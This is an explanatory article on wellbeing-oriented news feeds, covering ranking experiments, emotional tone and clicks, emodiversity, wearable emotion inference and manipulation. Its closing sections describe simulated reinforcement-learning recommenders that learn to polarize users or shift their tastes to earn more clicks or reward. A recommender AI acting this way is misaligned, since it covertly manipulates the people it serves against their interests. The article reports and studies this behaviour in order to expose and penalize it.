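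The team reports that the new rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 on X. These figures are meant to cover all five rankings, but they are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two "bridging" rankings alone. The simple average of the five results for X is only about 0.13 minutes, and one of the five rankings, Diverse Approval, cut time on X by half a minute. So at best, only some of the kinder rankings increase use of X.

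People also liked the altered feeds slightly less, as measured by a user experience index that combines reports of meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting experiences and content that seemed bad for the world. Most of the drop came from the Challenging Stereotypes and Add News feeds, although Add News also produced the largest estimated reduction in polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* offers two possible reasons for the drop. The team had no chance to refine the rankings with users beforehand, and more news about political opponents may be depressing.

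### What a change of tone costs a publisher

A news site can also keep the same stories and change their emotional tone. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Hope, Fear, or Anger?*, Eknes-Riple, Jeng and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to rewrite 150 *Washington Post* opinion articles about politics, immigration and climate in angry, fearful and hopeful versions. They asked 150 Americans which of the three emotions they felt and which topics they liked most and least, then let them browse the rewritten articles.

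Readers spent about 12 seconds longer on angry articles than on hopeful ones, but the sample was small and the true difference could be anything from half a second to 24 seconds. The odds of a click were 44% higher for fearful articles than for the other two kinds combined, and 26% lower for hopeful ones. Anger had no clear effect on clicks. Fear does not always attract clicks, since fearful words lowered them in the Upworthy experiments. The comparison also lacks a neutral version, so hopeful articles may have drawn fewer clicks only relative to more alarming rewrites.

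If 10% of visitors click on the other versions of a story, these estimates imply that about 13.8% would click on a fearful version and 7.6% on a hopeful one. A publisher that sells advertising by the page view would lose roughly a quarter of its clicks by choosing the hopeful version over one that 10% click on. If the pattern held, software that tests several tones and keeps the most-clicked one would end up with the fearful version, even if nobody intended to frighten readers.

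The loss to a publisher varies, however. In the experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit, less hostile rankings changed use only slightly, and sometimes increased it. Subscriptions also matter, because a reader who feels worn down may click often and still cancel. Eknes-Riple and colleagues measured a single session and never asked about mood at the end, so we cannot tell from their results whether the hopeful articles made anyone feel better.

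The researchers did find that matching an article to the reader's mood made it more attractive. An article on a person's least favourite subject had nearly four times the odds of becoming their favourite if its tone matched their current emotion. The researchers see this as a way to interest people in subjects they usually avoid. For an anxious reader, though, the matching article is the frightening one. A publisher that knew readers' moods could use them to win attention, even though the most profitable article to show might be the worst one for the reader.

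### Whether variety itself helps

The case for an emotionally varied feed draws on the psychological idea of emodiversity, the variety of emotions a person feels. Quoidbach, Gruber and colleagues introduced it in 2014 in *Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem*, by analogy with biodiversity. They measured it by applying Shannon entropy to how often a person feels each emotion.

Their larger study surveyed 35,844 people, most of them French, recruited through a television programme about happiness. Participants rated how often they felt nine positive and nine negative emotions, from 0 (never) to 4 (most of the time), and answered a questionnaire on depression. People with more varied emotions had fewer symptoms of depression, even after the researchers controlled for overall levels of positive and negative emotion. People with more varied negative emotions also had fewer symptoms, especially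 if they felt a lot of negative emotion. In a second study, which used the health insurance records of 1,273 Belgian adults, those with more varied emotions visited the doctor less often.

Quoidbach and colleagues found only a weak link between emotional variety and depression, accounting for about 1% of the differences between people. When they analysed all 18 emotions together, a person one standard deviation higher in variety had 0.07 standard deviations less depression, while a person one standard deviation higher in average negative emotion had 0.55 standard deviations more. Some of that gap exists because depression questionnaires include questions about low mood. Still, designers have little reason to pursue variety if the same effort could reduce distress.

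In 2017 the psychologists Nick Brown and James Coyne argued that even the weak link might be an artefact. Ecologists apply Shannon's formula to counts of animals, where four is four times as many as one, but a questionnaire answer of 4 does not mean four times as much fear as an answer of 1. The formula also ignores the overall level of emotion. Someone who answers 1 for all nine negative emotions gets the same maximum score (ln 9, about 2.20) as someone who answers 4 for all nine.

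Brown and Coyne also reanalysed the data. They attributed one study's results to an unsuitable regression procedure and the other's to suppression, in which a variable appears to predict an outcome only because it overlaps with another variable in the model. The original team replied that its findings were robust and had been replicated. *Associations between caregiver‐adolescent emodiversity and internalizing symptoms* records that the argument over whether entropy is an appropriate measure continued.

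Newer data have not settled the question. Wright, Jones and Johnson (2026), in *Emodiversity Among U.S. Emerging Adults*, surveyed more than 1,400 American students and followed a separate group over time. Variety in positive emotions was associated with better health at the time of the survey but did not predict later health. Variety in negative emotions had little connection to current health but some to later health. The earlier studies they review also conflict, with some linking varied negative emotions to better physical health and others to more depression and anxiety.

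Even a firm link between emodiversity and wellbeing would not show that a varied feed is good for people. Emodiversity describes the emotions someone feels over a month of daily life, while a recommender controls only the mix of emotion labels on the articles it lists. Depression may also narrow the range of a person's emotions. If so, variety is a sign of health, and adding more would not treat the depression.

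### Kinder stories

Experiments with specific kinds of content have had more encouraging results. In 2021 Kathryn Buchanan and colleagues showed people a few minutes of material about the pandemic, as a Twitter feed in one study and a YouTube video in another. News about the virus lowered positive feelings compared with seeing nothing, but stories about kind acts during the pandemic did not. Both were about the pandemic, so people apparently reacted to what the stories described and not just to a reminder of the virus.

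Buchanan and Gillian Sandstrom then tested, in a study published in 2023, whether stories of kindness could reduce the harm done by news of cruelty. They showed people news of cruelty, such as a terrorist attack, then showed some of them stories of people helping others. Those participants felt less bad than people who had seen only the cruelty, and they kept more of their faith in human goodness. Amusing stories also helped, but less than stories of kindness did.

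This comes closer than any of the ranking experiments to what a wellbeing feed would do, and it suggests that the type of content used to offset the rest matters more than the number of emotions in the list. The effects on mood were immediate and occurred in an artificial setting. Nobody knows whether a tenth story about kindness in a week would still improve mood, or whether readers who are free to scroll would choose such stories.

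### Calmer but less informed

Shabahang and Weber argue in *How should we approach negative news in the media?* that people need bad news to recognise threats, and that societies need it to notice injustice and act. They object to fixed quotas, such as one positive report for every three negative ones. In a war or at the start of a pandemic, there may not be enough good news to fill the quota, and a feed that filled it anyway would misrepresent events. They cite a study that followed people over time and linked avoiding the news to greater belief in false claims about COVID-19, such as that gargling with salt water prevents it. This link doesn't prove that avoiding the news misleads people, because those who distrust the media may both avoid the news and believe rumours.

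Allcott's Facebook experiment is better evidence of a trade-off because it randomly assigned people to leave the site or stay. Those who left felt a little better, but their knowledge of current news fell by about 0.19 standard deviations, roughly twice the gain in wellbeing. Leaving is a bigger change than re-ranking posts, and it removes useful posts along with upsetting ones.

Stray and colleagues also tested news knowledge by asking participants which of five recent headlines were true. Overall, their rankings made no significant difference to scores. Add News did not improve scores even though it put more journalism into the feed. The ranking that demoted fear and outrage did not significantly lower scores, although the estimate is consistent with a loss of up to about 0.16 standard deviations. Across all five rankings, participants who were not Democrats scored 0.15 standard deviations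 lower than the control group. This could be due to chance, because the team examined many subgroups and outcomes, but it is a reason to check which groups lose information as well as the average loss.

A feed that is too grim can also leave people uninformed, because they stop reading. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, most commonly because of its effect on their mood. Without a gentler selection, they may read no news at all. A calmer feed might therefore leave people who had given up on the news better informed, although committed readers would learn less if it hid important stories. No experiment has yet compared these two effects.

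Much of the effect on readers depends on which stories the feed removes. A fifth report of the same murder adds distress and almost no information, so a reader loses little without it. Emotion labels don't measure a story's importance, so a feed that re-ranks by them also needs an editor or some other way to judge what matters. Shabahang and Weber would instead keep the same stories and have people pause before, during and after bad news to judge whether they can take more. They say this approach still needs testing. They tell readers to watch for tension, sweating and restlessness, the kinds of signs that a feed with body sensors would try to detect for them.

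## How body signals become an estimate of what a reader feels

Emotion inference means estimating what a person feels from body signals, behaviour or words. Most body signals come from the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and blood vessels without conscious effort. This system readies the body for action or rest. It responds to coffee, climbing stairs and hot weather as well as to bad news, so a sensor can record the response but not its cause.

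### What each sensor measures

| Signal | What the sensor measures | What it cannot tell | Consumer devices in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical heart rate | Light reflected from the skin, which changes as blood pulses through it | Whether a fast pulse comes from dread, delight or exercise | Nearly all smartwatches and fitness bands |
| Heart rate variability | Differences in the time between heartbeats | Whether stress, breathing or posture changed them | Most of the same devices |
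| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current crosses the skin, which rises with sweat | Whether the excitement is pleasant | A few watches; Google added a sensor to its Pixel Watch in 2023 |
| Skin temperature | Warmth at the wrist or finger | Whether the person or the room changed | Many watches and rings |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes point, for how long, and pupil width | Whether feeling, brightness or movement drew the reaction | Some headsets, such as Apple's Vision Pro, and more roughly some phones |
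| Camera-based pulse | Faint colour changes in the face with each heartbeat | The cause of a fast pulse; poor light and movement also spoil the reading | Phones with a front camera and a suitable app |
| Brain signals | Electrical activity at the scalp | Which emotion a person feels, with any reliability | Specialist headbands, often for meditation |

According to *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data*, optical sensors agree reasonably well with an electrocardiogram, the medical recording of the heart's electrical activity, when the wearer is resting or asleep. Someone reading on a sofa is close to resting.

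Heart rate variability is harder to measure because it depends on small differences in timing. At about 60 beats a minute, successive gaps between beats might last 960, 1,040 and 990 milliseconds. The gaps usually vary less under stress than at rest. An electrocardiogram worn on the chest measures the gaps more accurately than a wristband, according to *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*. Garmin, which makes sports watches, uses heart rate variability to produce a "stress score" from 0 to 100. The method is proprietary, and Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) say in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* that the published description is not detailed enough to reproduce it.

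Skin conductance and pupil width mainly follow arousal, according to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*. The same paper treats heart rate as a guide to valence, but the evidence conflicts. In *Psychophysiological Response Patterns to Affective Film Stimuli* (Bos, Jentgens and colleagues, 2013), people watched positive, negative and neutral films, and neither heart rate nor skin conductance distinguished the three. The startle reflex did, but measuring it requires sudden loud noises, which makes it impractical for a news feed meant to calm readers.

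Many things besides emotion affect gaze data. In *Emotion prediction through eye tracking in affective computing systems*, 175 people watched eight videos, and several gaze measures reflected the movement and sound in the videos. After the researchers corrected for those, the measures showed no link to emotional content. Mental effort can also be mistaken for emotion. Ji, Hettiachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Information Seeking Processes with Multiple Physiological Signals*, note that hard thinking usually goes with high arousal. A difficult article about pensions could therefore look like an upsetting one.

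Brain signals do not yet solve the problem of identifying what a reader feels. *Investigating Patterns for Self-Induced Emotion Recognition from EEG Signals* compares scalp recordings from people who deliberately brought on six emotions in themselves. The recordings differed significantly between emotions at frequencies above 30 cycles a second, but not below 12. Face and jaw muscles also produce fast electrical signals, so some of that difference may not come from the brain. On brain scans, no single region responds consistently and exclusively to one emotion, as *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* reports, though a pattern spread across many regions might.

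### From raw signal to ranking

The software first sets a personal baseline, because people's normal readings differ. It can express each reading as a distance from that person's average:

z = (reading − personal average) / personal standard deviation

Suppose a reader's heart rate averages 62 beats a minute while reading, with a standard deviation of 4. A rate of 70 is two standard deviations above that average (*z* = 2), which is unusually high for this reader. The same rate is low for someone who averages 76.

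The next choice is the time window. Siepe and colleagues had no theory of how long a feeling should show up in the body, so they tried five windows, from 15 minutes to four hours, and placed each one before, around or after the moment when a person reported a feeling. These windows are far too long to measure a reader's response to one article. Garmin's watches produce a stress score every three minutes, while half of the social media sessions in *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) lasted 1.4 minutes or less. A single score could cover a whole session, and nobody could tell which post had raised it. Skin conductance reacts within seconds and would suit single articles better, but few watches measure it.

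Movement is the main source of noise. It shifts the sensor against the skin, and exercise raises the pulse independently of the news. Software can use a motion sensor to identify and discard data from those periods. Garmin's software gives no stress score while the wearer is active, but posture and time of day can still affect the remaining scores, according to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*. Discarding data also leaves gaps, and in the study by Siepe and colleagues, the typical participant had no usable watch score for 42% of the moments of interest, partly because of movement.

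The software then reduces the remaining signal to features, such as the average heart rate, how much it varies and the number of steps. To interpret these features, it needs labels, which normally come from asking people how they feel. A program called a classifier learns which combinations of features tend to go with which labels. It can also pick up the researchers' assumptions. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes how scientists often start with categories such as anger and fear, pick film clips that separate them as cleanly as possible, and train a classifier to tell the categories apart. A classifier that succeeds may have learned to distinguish only those clips, and everyday anger may look quite different.

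The classifier's output is usually a probability, which a ranker can use directly. For example, it could serve as the vulnerability value in RankAid, the re-ranking method for people in crisis. At the strength of 0.2 used earlier, a vulnerability of 0.7 would lower the ranking score of an article with a risk of 0.9 by 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.13. The reduction would be the same if the classifier had mistaken the effects of running for signs of vulnerability.

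Before trusting the classifier's output, developers have to test it, either on new readings from the people who supplied the training data or on readings from people it has no data on. The second test is harder because people differ in their bodies, habits and ways of answering questions, but it is a better guide to how well the system will work for a new reader. If the same people appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can score well by recognising individuals and guessing "stressed" for anyone who usually reports stress, without detecting stress at all. The first test is still relevant to a feed that has collected a reader's answers for weeks, provided the test readings come from a later period than the training readings.

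Small studies with personal models can report very high accuracy. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a review, lists a 2020 study of 32 people in which such models reached up to 100% accuracy from skin conductance. Each participant supplied only three stress labels, for a lecture, an exam and a recovery period. A model could get all three right by distinguishing an exam from rest, regardless of what the person felt.

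### Does each emotion have a bodily signature?

Bad news causes measurable reactions. *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019), by Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir, tested this in 17 countries on six continents. The researchers recruited 1,156 people, according to The Psychologist, and recorded signals from finger sensors while participants watched BBC news stories. On average, skin conductance and heart rate variability were higher during negative stories than during positive ones. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country, and individuals varied a great deal, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. The researchers concluded that there is a large audience for positive news too.

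In this experiment, heart rate variability was higher during the bad news. This is a problem for anyone who plans to use a watch's stress score, because scores like Garmin's treat higher variability as a sign of relaxation. One explanation for the result is that the heart slows when people pay close attention to something outside themselves. A feed that relied on the score might classify reports of disasters as calming.

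The experiment compared negative news with positive news. Telling fear from anger or sadness is a different task, and psychologists have argued for about a century over whether body signals make it possible. On the classical view, each emotion has its own pattern of heart rate, sweating and other signals. The rival view is that the body prepares for whatever a person is about to do. An angry person may shout, cry or freeze, and each response makes different demands on the heart, so the same emotion can produce different patterns.

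*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies to test the two views. Emotions did change the body, with average increases in about 59% of the measures. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and reactions within a single emotion often varied widely. The method used to bring on the emotion, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of that variation.

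The fingerprint idea was attractive because some experiments in the collection found bodily differences between emotions, but it is hard to use because those differences vary between experiments. In a 1990 experiment by Robert Levenson, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, heart rate rose almost equally in anger and fear (0.86 and 0.91 on the analysis's scale of effects), but skin temperature rose in anger (0.47) and fell slightly in fear (−0.10). Warm skin might therefore have identified anger, but in a 2008 experiment skin temperature fell slightly in anger too (−0.09).

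*Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites a less negative review of 134 studies, in which the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig found that most bodily changes in anger went in a consistent direction. Heart rate and one measure of blood pressure tended to rise, while heart rate variability fell. This consistency alone doesn't show that each emotion has its own bodily fingerprint, because different emotions can produce the same changes. If anger and fear both reliably speed up the heart, a fast pulse is good evidence that something has happened but poor evidence of which emotion it was. Siegel and colleagues studied laboratory averages, so their results don't rule out that a model trained on one person for a long time would find patterns specific to that person.

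Arousal is therefore easier to detect than a specific emotion. A feed that receives these signals can narrow down the emotion better than a watch alone, because it also has a record of what was on the screen. A jump in skin conductance during a report of a school shooting is unlikely to be delight. An election result is harder to interpret because it can excite winners and losers alike. A feed with data on the reader's party preferences could still often make a good guess, and such guesses over many articles add up to a profile of the reader.

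### Stress scores compared with people's own reports

Siepe and colleagues ran the largest of the recent comparisons. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for nearly three months and, four times a day, rated their agreement with "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The stress analysis covered 730 of them. When a person's felt stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's stress score rose by only 0.026 standard deviations. A rise from 1 to 7 in felt stress went with an increase of about 3 points out of 100 in the watch's score.

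Time of day influenced the watch's scores far more than felt stress did. Felt stress alone explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores, while felt stress and time of day together explained about 13%. People also differed so much that, by the study's estimates, about a third of them probably had lower scores when they felt more stressed. The watch did somewhat better on tiredness and clearly better on sleep. A researcher on the project told Leiden University (2025) that the field's habit of calling wearable data "objective" may be a mistake.

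The study is a limited guide to news reading. It excluded people with moderate or severe depression, and the students' average stress rating was only 2.4, so it captured few moments of intense distress. Its main analysis also averaged the watch's scores over half an hour, which would hide a brief reaction to a headline. Studies with shorter measurements and better equipment have found a somewhat stronger link between body signals and stress, though it is often still small. *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors* describes a study with chest straps in which heart rate variability fell within ten minutes of people feeling stressed.

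Some of the mismatch may arise because the score measures something other than stress. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, Van der Mee and colleagues asked 95 students about their emotions five times a day for 28 days. The Garmin score was linked to positive emotions of high or moderate intensity, but not to intense negative ones. It was lower when people felt calm or relaxed. A feed that used the score to detect distress might interrupt people who were enjoying themselves.

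Heart rate may be a better measure of stress than a wearable's stress score. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) reports that heart rate had the strongest link with self-reported stress, while Garmin's score was only marginally useful for predicting it. According to *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, the researchers used a chest strap as well as a watch. Their finding suggests that a processed score can lose information from the raw signal.

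### What a smartwatch added to a phone

Ahmed and colleagues studied people using their own accounts in daily life, which is closer to how people would use a wellbeing feed. They gave 21 Android users, mostly students, an $80 smartwatch for a week. An app recorded when they used social media but not what they saw. After a session, it asked them to rate their regret from 1 to 7. The team collected ratings for 1,445 sessions and tried to predict, before each session began, whether the person would rate their regret above their own median. About a third of the sessions were rated above it.

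Regret is a judgement about how a person has spent their time, which differs from an emotion felt while reading. People can regret an hour of cat videos they enjoyed. Still, the study is a rare test of whether a body sensor adds anything to the information a phone already has.

The researchers report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen regretted session higher than a randomly chosen session that was not regretted. Suppose two regretted sessions score 0.8 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Always giving the most common answer can raise a model's accuracy but not its AUC.

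| Data used | People | AUC when the training data included the person | AUC for people absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone only | 21 | 0.732 | 0.536 |
| Watch only | 19 | 0.701 | 0.565 |
| Phone and watch | 19 | 0.740 | 0.555 |

The phone data included screen time, time of day and switching between apps. Adding the watch data raised AUC from 0.732 to 0.740, which is less than one more correctly ranked pair in a hundred. Dividing the data differently typically changed AUC by more than that, about 0.02. The two figures also cover slightly different groups, because two people had no watch data. For people absent from the training data, all three versions were barely better than guessing.

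Even the small gain is little evidence about the value of body signals. The watch recorded heart rate and skin temperature, but the feature-selection software dropped both. The combined model used screen time for that day and the day before, the day of the week, and the previous day's step count, which most phones can record without a watch. One passage in the paper lists heart rate and skin temperature among the watch's top predictors, but neither is in the list of features kept for the models.

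The results for familiar people are probably too high as well. Ahmed and colleagues divided each person's sessions at random, so sessions from the same day could end up in both the training and the test data. Three of the four features in the combined model have the same value all day. If somebody regretted most of Tuesday's sessions, the model could do well by using those features to identify the day. A working system could be trained only on earlier sessions.

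Ahmed and colleagues also describe 0.740 as an average of individual results, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Only five of the 19 people reached an AUC of 0.70, and their scores are too low to lift the average for all 19 above about 0.73. The 0.740 may instead come from pooling everyone's sessions, which they acknowledge gives higher values. Adding the watch raised one person's AUC from 0.677 to 0.791 and lowered another's from 0.760 to 0.695, so five people reached 0.70 with or without it. The team sees this as a sign that watches help some people, but the person who gained most had only 15 test sessions, so the gain could easily be chance.

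Asking users a question was more informative than any sensor. Regret was about twice as strongly linked to how far people felt they had overrun their intended time as to the length of the session. People rated both the overrun and their regret after the session, which may have strengthened the link. A system that acts before then cannot use the overrun rating, but it could ask people at the start how long they mean to stay.

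### Estimating mood without a body sensor

Christoph Gebhardt and colleagues compared behaviour and body signals in *Detecting Users' Emotional States during Passive Social Media Use* (2024). They recorded both while 29 people scrolled through a feed the researchers had put together. A classifier could recognise up to eight emotional states from the behavioural data alone, without the body sensors. This is notable because passive scrolling provides no typed words and few likes. However, the study used a laboratory and a controlled feed, and people may linger on a post because it contains more to look at. Some of what the classifier learned could therefore reflect the posts more than the feelings.

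Other researchers have worked with people's own feeds. Ruensuk, Cheon and colleagues (2021), in *How Do You Feel Online?*, used a smartphone's built-in sensors and reported accuracies of 94% for valence and 92% for arousal. *Affective State Prediction from Smartphone Touch and Sensor Data in the Wild* presents a system that turns screen touches into heat maps and predicts a person's state from them. Given the drop that Ahmed and colleagues found for unfamiliar people, figures like 94% may not hold for every new user.

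The words on a screen show what a person was exposed to, but they reveal less than pauses and touches about how the person responded. Džubur and Pejović logged more than 650,000 pieces of screen text from 12 people over two weeks and collected 787 reports of how they felt. Large language models had limited success at estimating valence and arousal from the text.

Readers who deny a feed access to their watch may do little to stop it from estimating their mood. The feed already records scrolling and pauses, and an app can often read a phone's motion sensors. If some users agree to wear sensors or answer questions about their mood, a company can use their data to train a model that estimates mood from behaviour, then apply it to everyone else. The evidence suggests that the estimates would be crude for someone whose data the model had not been trained on, and better for a regular user whose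 own answers were in the training data.

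## When steering a reader's feelings becomes manipulation

A feed can use even a crude estimate of a reader's mood to choose articles meant to change it. People often change each other's moods without anyone objecting, as when a friend tells jokes in a hospital ward. Whether a feed that does this is manipulating its readers depends largely on who chose the goal and what the readers know about it.

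### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Some describe it as influence that bypasses reason, some as pressure that falls short of force, and some as trickery. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) offer a more exact version of the trickery view. They define manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing people's choices by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes alternatives, because both usually happen openly.

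Susser and colleagues apply their account of manipulation to nudges, small changes to the setting in which people choose. They don't count a nutrition label as manipulative, because it is open and helps people think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulative, because it relies on a habit that diners don't notice. A wellbeing feed that puts calming stories at the top is much like the cafeteria. Susser and colleagues hold that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because people no longer understand why they act as they do. A large benefit can outweigh that harm, in their view.

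Their definition concerns decisions, but a wellbeing feed acts on feelings. A calmer mood matters only if it changes a choice, such as whether to keep reading or buy something. Klenk and Hancock raise another objection in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces autonomy has to show it with evidence. (Jeffrey Hancock was also an author of the 2014 Facebook study.) In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) accept that secrecy is a useful warning sign of manipulation but caution against tying the two too closely. For example, a countdown clock on a shopping site hurries people even though it is in plain view.

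Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, avoid a single definition and propose four criteria.

| Criterion | What it asks | Why it is hard to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the person increase the system's reward in training? | A system can have an incentive and never act on it |
| Intent | Does the system influence people systematically, as if it had planned to? | Researchers do not agree on how to measure planning in software |
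| Covertness | How unaware is the person of the influence? | People may know that a feed exists but not how it works |
| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Somebody has to decide which changes are bad and what would have happened otherwise |

Intent in this sense does not imply that a system has a mind, and it does not relieve the system's designers of responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but do not agree.

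### Who sets the goal

Suppose a reader turns on a setting for a calmer feed after nine in the evening. The software has an incentive to change the reader's mood and does so systematically, but the reader knows the aim and chose it. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone asks a recommender to influence them to learn more mathematics, and they think such consent can be meaningful. The setting may even reflect the reader's wishes better than clicks do, since someone who keeps opening murder reports may wish they didn't. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that feeds built on behaviour serve people's impulses and frustrate the desires they endorse on reflection.

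This consent has limits. A reader who asks for calm has not agreed to miss a flood warning, and someone who blocks war news may need it later if a cousin joins the army. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what influence they want and, afterwards, whether they approve of the change. But later approval is weak evidence, because the feed may have altered the standards the reader uses to judge the change.

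A publisher could instead weight everyone's feed toward calming content without telling readers. It has an incentive to do so if calmer readers keep their subscriptions. Its intent is fairly clear because an employee chose the weighting, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one can attribute intent to a system based on its designers' aims or its foreseeable effects. The influence is covert, but the harm is doubtful because readers may feel better.

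Television bulletins have long ended with a light story. Few people would call that manipulation, because every viewer gets the same story and can see what it is for. A feed that changes the subject when one reader's pulse rises is much closer to manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because it acts on a personal weakness at a moment the reader cannot identify. The publisher's interests may also conflict with the reader's, since the experiment by Eknes-Riple and colleagues suggests that frightening articles attract anxious readers.

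There is much less doubt that steering feelings is manipulative when a sponsor pays to change the recommender's goal. For example, a home security company might pay to have burglary reports appear more often, shortly before its own advert, in the feeds of people who react strongly to such reports. Every report may be accurate, but manipulation does not require lies. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes. Readers who saw a "sponsored" label on the advert would still not know that the company had also paid to promote the reports around it. Susser and colleagues condemn a similar tactic: showing a psychiatrist's adverts to people suspected of depression only at the hours when they probably feel worst.

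Such a sponsor would only need to change the reward in an existing kind of recommender. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to push users' political beliefs apart or bring them closer together. Sparr presents this as a warning about future systems and does not claim that anyone is doing it now.

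### Influence that nobody intended

Software can also learn to influence people in ways that nobody chose. The risk is greatest with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the mood-improving recommender ESMR. The argument needs three terms, shown here for an imaginary feed that rewards a calm pulse:

- The state is the information available to the software when it chooses, such as the reader's recent articles and pulse readings.
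- The action is the next article.
- The reward is −z, where z is again the number of standard deviations by which the reader's pulse is above their personal average. If the pulse is below average, z is negative and the reward is positive.

The software learns to maximise the total reward over many articles, but the reward doesn't measure whether the reader enjoyed or needed an article. A joke that raises the pulse by one standard deviation loses a point, just as a frightening report would, while a dull article that leaves the pulse slightly below average gains a little. The software may therefore learn to favour dull articles. It may also learn to leave out an evacuation warning that raises the pulse by two standard deviations, because showing it loses two points.

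The recommender could also change what the reader cares about. The state doesn't include the reader's tastes because no sensor measures them, but the articles affect those tastes, which in turn affect the pulse. Suppose a reader follows politics, and the usual mix of articles earns 0.2 points per article, or 6 points over 30 articles. Celebrity gossip irritates this reader at first and loses 0.1 points per article. After ten such articles, the reader has lost interest in politics and finds gossip soothing, so each further one earns 0.5 points. Thirty gossip articles therefore earn −1 + 20 × 0.5 = 9 points, 3 more than the usual mix.

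With these invented numbers, gossip earns more than the usual mix only if the software plans more than 20 articles ahead. Over 15 articles, gossip would earn 1.5 points and the usual mix 3. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show more generally that, under fairly weak conditions, a system rewarded for people's reactions at each moment always has an incentive to change those people if it plans far enough ahead. Shortening the planning horizon is an imperfect remedy because it can create other incentives to influence people. Companies also retrain and adjust even short-sighted systems to increase profit, which can likewise push those systems toward changing people.

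The two accounts of manipulation differ on a feed that dulls its readers by accident. Susser and colleagues require an intention, so they would not count the feed as manipulative. Under the four criteria, it could be manipulative if it dulled readers systematically, without their knowledge and to their detriment.

### Experiments on simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a small simulation in which a recommender shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns a point for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each post from the opposing side makes left- and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side,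 up to a limit of 75%.

The recommender learned a strategy that worked in stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it collected clicks on left-wing posts from these users, whom it had made more partisan. It did the reverse to right-wing users and left the centrist alone. It also used the strategy on users it had not been trained on.

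A much cruder method got about as many clicks by showing ten posts at random and then showing only posts from the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the software settled on the manipulative strategy even though a safer one worked nearly as well. But about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so the crude method must have polarized people a little too. The result also depends on the built-in rule that opposing posts make people more partisan. That rule draws on a 2018 field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found a clear effect among Republicans but not among Democrats.

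Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty to discourage recommenders from shifting users' tastes. Their simulated users behaved more predictably if they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. The penalty lowers the recommender's reward if its choices would not also have suited the user's original tastes, or the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were by each standard.

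| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead satisfied users' tastes after changing them, but its choices were worthless by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this. The high totals in the last two rows are weaker evidence of success than they appear, because the penalized systems were trained to maximise that total. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few publishers would accept it voluntarily.

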